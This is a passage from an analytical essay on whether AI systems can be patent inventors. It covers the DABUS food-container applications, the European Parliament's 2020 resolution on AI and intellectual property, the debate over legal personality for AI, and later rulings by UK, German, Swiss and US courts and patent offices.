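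A human also had to interpret the result. The output for the container began "food drink in fractal bottle increase surface area making faster heat transfer" and ended with a few words about warming, cooling, convenience and pleasure. Patentology's *Profile of the Creator of AI ‘Inventor’ DABUS Raises More Questions* (2023) calls this barely a coherent sentence and asks who worked out what a fractal bottle is and how to make one. The quoted output does not mention containers locking together, which the application presents as a main advantage, so either DABUS produced more than these critics quote or a person added that part.

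Abbott had already answered part of this. He claimed only that no human used inventive skill on the particular invention, not that no humans were involved. Building a general problem-solving machine does not make someone the inventor of everything it later produces, and neither does giving it an obvious problem. Thaler made a similar point when he said that nobody had asked him to list his parents and teachers as inventors.

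The comparison works for general training, but not for a mentor who steers the search towards a particular idea. Abbott himself accepts that a person may be an inventor if it takes skill to pick the best of an AI's many suggestions. By that test, whoever mentored DABUS and made sense of its output has a fair claim to be an inventor of the container. George and Walsh conclude that DABUS was more likely a tool or, less plausibly, a joint inventor with Thaler, and the published evidence supports their conclusion.

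The EPO did not look into any of this. Third parties commented during the first appeal, but the board disregarded their comments because the case did not concern whether an AI system can invent without human direction. The board took Thaler's account as given and refused the application on that basis.

Siemens might have made a better test case. According to Abbott, the company could not apply for patents on some AI output because it could not identify anyone who qualified as the inventor. A company in that position does not file, so the EPO never sees its case. This may be part of the reason the board in 2021 knew of no other applicant with Thaler's problem.

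## What the report says about inventions made by AI

Paragraphs 13 to 15 of the European Parliament's 2020 resolution on Séjourné's report discuss inventions that no human made. Parliament wanted the law to protect them, but did not say who should count as the inventor or who should own a patent. In 2021, the European Patent Office's appeal board thought that legislators should decide what happens to such inventions.

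### No legal personality for AI

In paragraph 9 of the draft, Séjourné wrote that the automation of creative work raised questions about who owns the results, and that it would not be appropriate to give AI legal personality. He did not distinguish between artistic works and technical inventions. In paragraph 13 of the resolution, Parliament narrowed the point to "content of an artistic nature" and added a reason, "the negative impact of such a possibility on incentives for human creators". That English wording appears in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, an article that argues against Parliament's position.

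Read literally, paragraph 13 rejects legal personality only in connection with art. Parliament almost certainly did not mean to leave the question open for inventions. In its resolution on civil liability, adopted the same day, it said that any change in the law should start by clarifying that AI systems have "neither legal personality nor human conscience".

The reason Parliament added is weak, because an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator loses them whether the copyright belongs to the AI, its owner or nobody. Images that nobody owns might do more harm, since anyone could use them for free. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* criticizes the reason as protectionism and predicts that protectionism will fail here as it did for Europe's old telephone monopolies. The article also points out that companies have no conscience either, and proposes a "digital person"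 that humans would run much as they run a company.

The comparison with companies shows that legal personality doesn't require a mind, but having it would not make an AI system an inventor. Siemens has full legal personality and can own patents, sell them and sue over them, but the EPO would not accept it as an inventor because inventors have to be human. The EPO would reject an AI with the same legal status for the same reason. Legislators could also let applicants name an AI as inventor, and give the patent to the AI's owner, without making the AI a legal person. Legal personality therefore matters less for inventions than the attention it gets suggests.

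Parliament had been more open to the idea in February 2017, when it asked the Commission to consider a special legal status for robots in the long run. The most sophisticated autonomous robots might become "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. According to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, critics wrote to the Commission to object. They argued that if the status were modelled on a human being, robots would acquire human rights, such as the right to dignity or to pay. If it were modelled on a company, people would have to represent and direct the robot, and the critics said there were no such people.

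The 2017 idea was about who pays for damage, not who owns an invention, so Parliament could have kept it in 2020 without contradicting its rejection of AI owning rights. Parliament nevertheless dropped it in the liability resolution. Unlike the draft, the resolution on intellectual property lists the 2017 text among the documents Parliament took into account, but it does not explain the change.

### AI as a tool and AI as the source

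In paragraph 14, Parliament distinguished human creations made with the help of AI from creations that AI generates. It said that existing law still applies when AI is only a tool, but that AI-generated creations raise new problems, including ownership, inventorship, fair payment and the risk that a few companies would come to dominate the market.

The rule about using AI as a tool began as a rule about copyright. An amendment in the culture committee, reproduced by Parltrack, would have kept "the current copyright framework" for authors who use AI as an aid. Parliament widened this to intellectual property in general, so the rule covers an engineer who uses AI, although the wording still refers only to an "author".

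Parliament also wanted to distinguish rights in AI technology from rights in what the technology generates. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, had proposed nearly the same distinction in amendment 96, according to Parltrack's *10 Amendments of Brando BENIFEI related to 2020/2015(INI)*. Under this distinction, a company with a patent on a neural network that designs antennas does not automatically own every antenna its customers design with it.

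Parliament did not say how to distinguish AI-assisted inventions from AI-generated ones. Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for molecules that block a certain protein, receives 500 suggestions, tests twenty and finds one that works. The chemist chose the target and did the tests, but the system suggested the molecule. Under paragraph 14, existing law is enough if the chemist invented the molecule, but there is an unsolved problem if the system did.

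Séjourné was franker in recital K of his draft, as barnoldlaw reproduces it, where he admitted that the two kinds of creation are sometimes difficult to tell apart. In recital J of the resolution, Parliament instead called it important to distinguish them. But it also asked in paragraph 9 for more research on how to evaluate the human contribution, which suggests that members knew they had no test.

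Séjourné's explanatory statement contains the beginnings of a test for when a human is the inventor. He writes that humans remain fundamental in programming AI, selecting its input data and applying its results. If any one of these roles is enough to make a human the inventor, hardly any inventions are AI-generated, and the food container that Thaler attributed to DABUS is not one of them. But the programmer of a general system may never have heard of the protein a chemist develops with it, so programming alone seems too remote from the invention to make someone its inventor.

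### Protection for technical creations

In paragraph 10 of the draft, Séjourné asked only for "consideration" of protecting AI-generated creations, whether technical or artistic. In paragraph 15, Parliament insisted that the law must protect technical creations generated by AI, to encourage investment and improve legal certainty, but said that artistic works that AI produces autonomously might not qualify for copyright.

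Parliament reasoned that copyright requires originality, which it tied to the personality of a human author. Séjourné had leaned towards judging the result rather than the process, citing the *Next Rembrandt*, a painting generated by AI after its makers had digitised 346 of Rembrandt's works. Parliament did not adopt his approach for art, but patent examiners already judge the result without asking how the applicant arrived at it.

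That makes the split easier to understand, but patent law also requires a human, at a different point. The EPO had refused Thaler's applications nine months earlier because they named no human inventor. Parliament listed inventorship as a problem in paragraph 14 but demanded protection in paragraph 15 without solving it. The protection would not have to be a patent, since Parliament referred to the legal framework for intellectual property, which also includes trade secrets and could include a new kind of right.

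The sources differ by one word on who the protection is for. Digital Watch's *European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopts reports on AI* reports that the version the committee sent to the full chamber sought certainty for citizens, businesses and "investors". The official Dutch text of the resolution Parliament adopted has *uitvinders* (inventors) and describes them as among the main users of AI. So even in a sentence about AI-generated inventions, Parliament seems to have pictured the inventor as a person using AI. This gives some support to naming that person on the application, but it is a weak basis for a rule of patent law.

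### Who may own the rights

Many readers concluded that Parliament wanted only humans to own intellectual property rights, which is wrong on two counts. The law firm Wiggin's *European Parliament adopts report on Artificial Intelligence and intellectual property rights* makes this claim, and Irish Tech News has almost the same sentence, so both probably took it from the same announcement.

In October, Parliament recommended that only "natural or legal persons" should own any such rights, and legal persons include companies. Séjourné's explanatory statement in April had proposed giving copyright to the natural person who prepares and publishes a work, so "only humans" describes his proposal better than Parliament's text.

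The recommendation is also about copyright. It directly follows a request for uniform copyright rules on AI-generated works, and it concerns whoever created "the work" lawfully and with permission for any copyrighted material used. AI4Media's *Intellectual property rights in AI initiatives* lists it under copyright. The draft makes this clearer because it would have rewarded the person who publishes the work, whereas an inventor who publishes before filing usually loses the chance of a European patent.

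At least one committee member wanted to go further through Amendment 104, which would have treated some AI output as equivalent to "intellectual works or inventions" that copyright or patents could protect. The amendment also dealt with who should own the rights. Parliament did not adopt the reference to inventions, but its summary of the resolution added to the confusion by putting the ownership rule under the heading "Patent protection".

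### Parliament and the EPO compared

Parliament did not compare its position with the DABUS refusals, but others soon did. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Acknowledging AI as an Inventor of IP* discusses the two together and concludes that both were meant to protect humans' intellectual property rights by keeping AI from claiming them.

Parliament and the EPO both denied AI legal personality. But the EPO was applying a treaty to two applications and did not have to decide whether AI systems should have legal personality, whereas Parliament was advising on future law and thought they should not. A legislature could change its mind about that, and the EPO would then have a new law to apply. The EPO could not have achieved Parliament's goal of protecting AI-generated inventions on its own, even if it agreed with it.

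The two texts also differ on protection. Thaler could have quoted paragraph 15 in his appeal to support his argument that the law should encourage investment in inventive machines, but not to show that DABUS was an inventor or that he should receive the patent.

### Ways to fill the gap

The simplest response is to leave inventions without a human inventor unprotected. Anyone could then use them, and if AI makes inventing cheap, society may no longer need to reward it with a twenty-year monopoly. The argument for this is weakest for medicines, where thinking of a molecule costs little compared with testing it. Gareth Jones of BenevolentAI, a British company that uses AI to discover drugs, said in Managing IP's *AI inventorship denial not surprising but is step towards change* that having no protection for the output "ruins the business model". Companies could also keep their methods secret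 or not mention what the AI did. Leaving these inventions unprotected would also contradict paragraph 15.

The Commission's study of November 2020 gives a different reason to leave the law alone: there may be no inventions made by AI alone. The researchers assumed that AI did not invent anything fully autonomously and would not for the foreseeable future. They treated AI as a tool in human hands and did not ask whether it should ever count as an inventor. Their term "AI-assisted outputs" includes things generated by AI, which Parliament put in a separate category. The European Commission lists meteorology, journalism and pharmaceutical research as its priority areas.

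The assumption was reasonable in 2020, but it is much weaker now that AI agents can work for long stretches without human direction. Trabucco, in a thesis at Bocconi University in Milan, also reports a consensus that AI cannot yet invent autonomously, and considers an invention without an inventor a remote possibility. But if even one in a thousand applications involved such an invention, the EPO would receive a couple of hundred of them a year.

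Abbott's solution is to name the AI as the inventor. The application would be truthful, and the people behind the machine would keep their incentive. The World Economic Forum (2025) objects that AI does not need incentives, but Abbott wants the reward to go to the machine's owner. A harder problem is that the law would need a new rule to transfer the right from the machine to its owner. Companies might also abuse such a rule. In Germany, for example, an employer must generally pay employees for inventions it claims from them, so it could save money by crediting the software instead.

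Alternatively, the applicant could name no one, as Thaler tried in his fallback request. This avoids naming either a false human inventor or a machine, but it leaves unclear who owns the patent. Trabucco argues that without a human inventor the right to a patent never arises, so the machine's owner has nothing to receive. Legislators could fix this by giving the right directly to whoever ran the system, but they would have to choose between the developer, the owner and the user, who in the chemist's case might be three different companies.

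A new right, separate from patents, would allow the EU to make that choice from scratch. It could last for less than twenty years and belong to whoever invested in the result. The EU could also create it without the EPO's member states, since the EU treaties allow for European intellectual property rights. In 1996 the EU created a comparable right for databases, which protects the investment in them even if no creativity was involved. *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* presents this as a better approach than the one lawmakers took with software, which they fitted into copyright.

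The database right is not an encouraging precedent, though. One member of the culture committee wanted it repealed, citing the Commission's first evaluation as evidence that European database production had fallen after its introduction. Applicants would also have a strong reason to avoid a weaker right for AI inventions by finding a human to name as the inventor, if that could get them a full patent.

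The remaining option is to name the human who used the AI, or its owner. This is the only option that can lead to a patent without a new law, and most applicants probably do it already. Murgitroyd's *How to handle AI inventors on patent applications* notes that both the EPO and the UK office have suggested this, but also that inventors and applicants are often different. A company that owns the AI cannot name itself as the inventor, so it has to find an employee who contributed enough to qualify. Abbott's objection that this rewards people for merely asking a machine is fair, and its strength depends on how much human contribution courts require.

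### What courts and patent offices have accepted since

The UK Supreme Court ruled in December 2023 that an AI system cannot be an inventor under British law, and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to its inventions. It did not decide whether the law should protect inventions made by AI. The judges said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a very sophisticated tool.

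In June 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice agreed that only a human can be an inventor, but let Thaler name himself with the added words that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court considered that a human who has significantly influenced the result can be the inventor, and that no known system looks for inventions without any human preparation or influence. Five months later, the EPO's examiners rejected almost the same words in the divisional application for the food container. An applicant can therefore describe the AI's role in a way that is accepted for a German patent but rejected by the EPO.

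In June 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court also refused to let DABUS be named as the inventor, but allowed Thaler to be named instead. It gave weight to the fact that he had recognised the system's output as an invention and applied for a patent on it. This reasoning is generous, because it would clearly make the chemist with the 500 molecules an inventor, and perhaps also someone who only noticed that a machine had produced something useful.

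The United States is stricter about what the human must do. Its patent office refused Thaler's application in 2020, partly because American law defines invention through "conception", which happens in the inventor's mind. In November 2025 the office replaced its guidance on AI. It now compares AI to laboratory equipment and asks whether a human formed a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. It had earlier used a test for joint inventors, based on whether a person contributed significantly, but AI cannot be a joint inventor because it is not a person. The chemist's position is less secure in the United States than in Switzerland, because the system produced the complete molecule before the chemist had thought of it.

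South Africa is the exception, having granted Thaler a patent in 2021 with DABUS as the inventor. But its patent office does not examine whether an invention deserves a patent, so the grant is a weak precedent.

Parliament has since become firmer about art made by AI. In March 2026 it held that content fully generated by AI should get no copyright, according to the European Parliament's *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU’s creative sector*. In 2020 it had said only that such works might not qualify. The 2026 resolution (European Parliament, 2026) refers back to the one on Séjourné's report, but it is about copyright and does not specify who the inventor is, which paragraph 15 also left out. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not do so either, because it regulates how companies develop and use AI systems and has no rules on inventorship.
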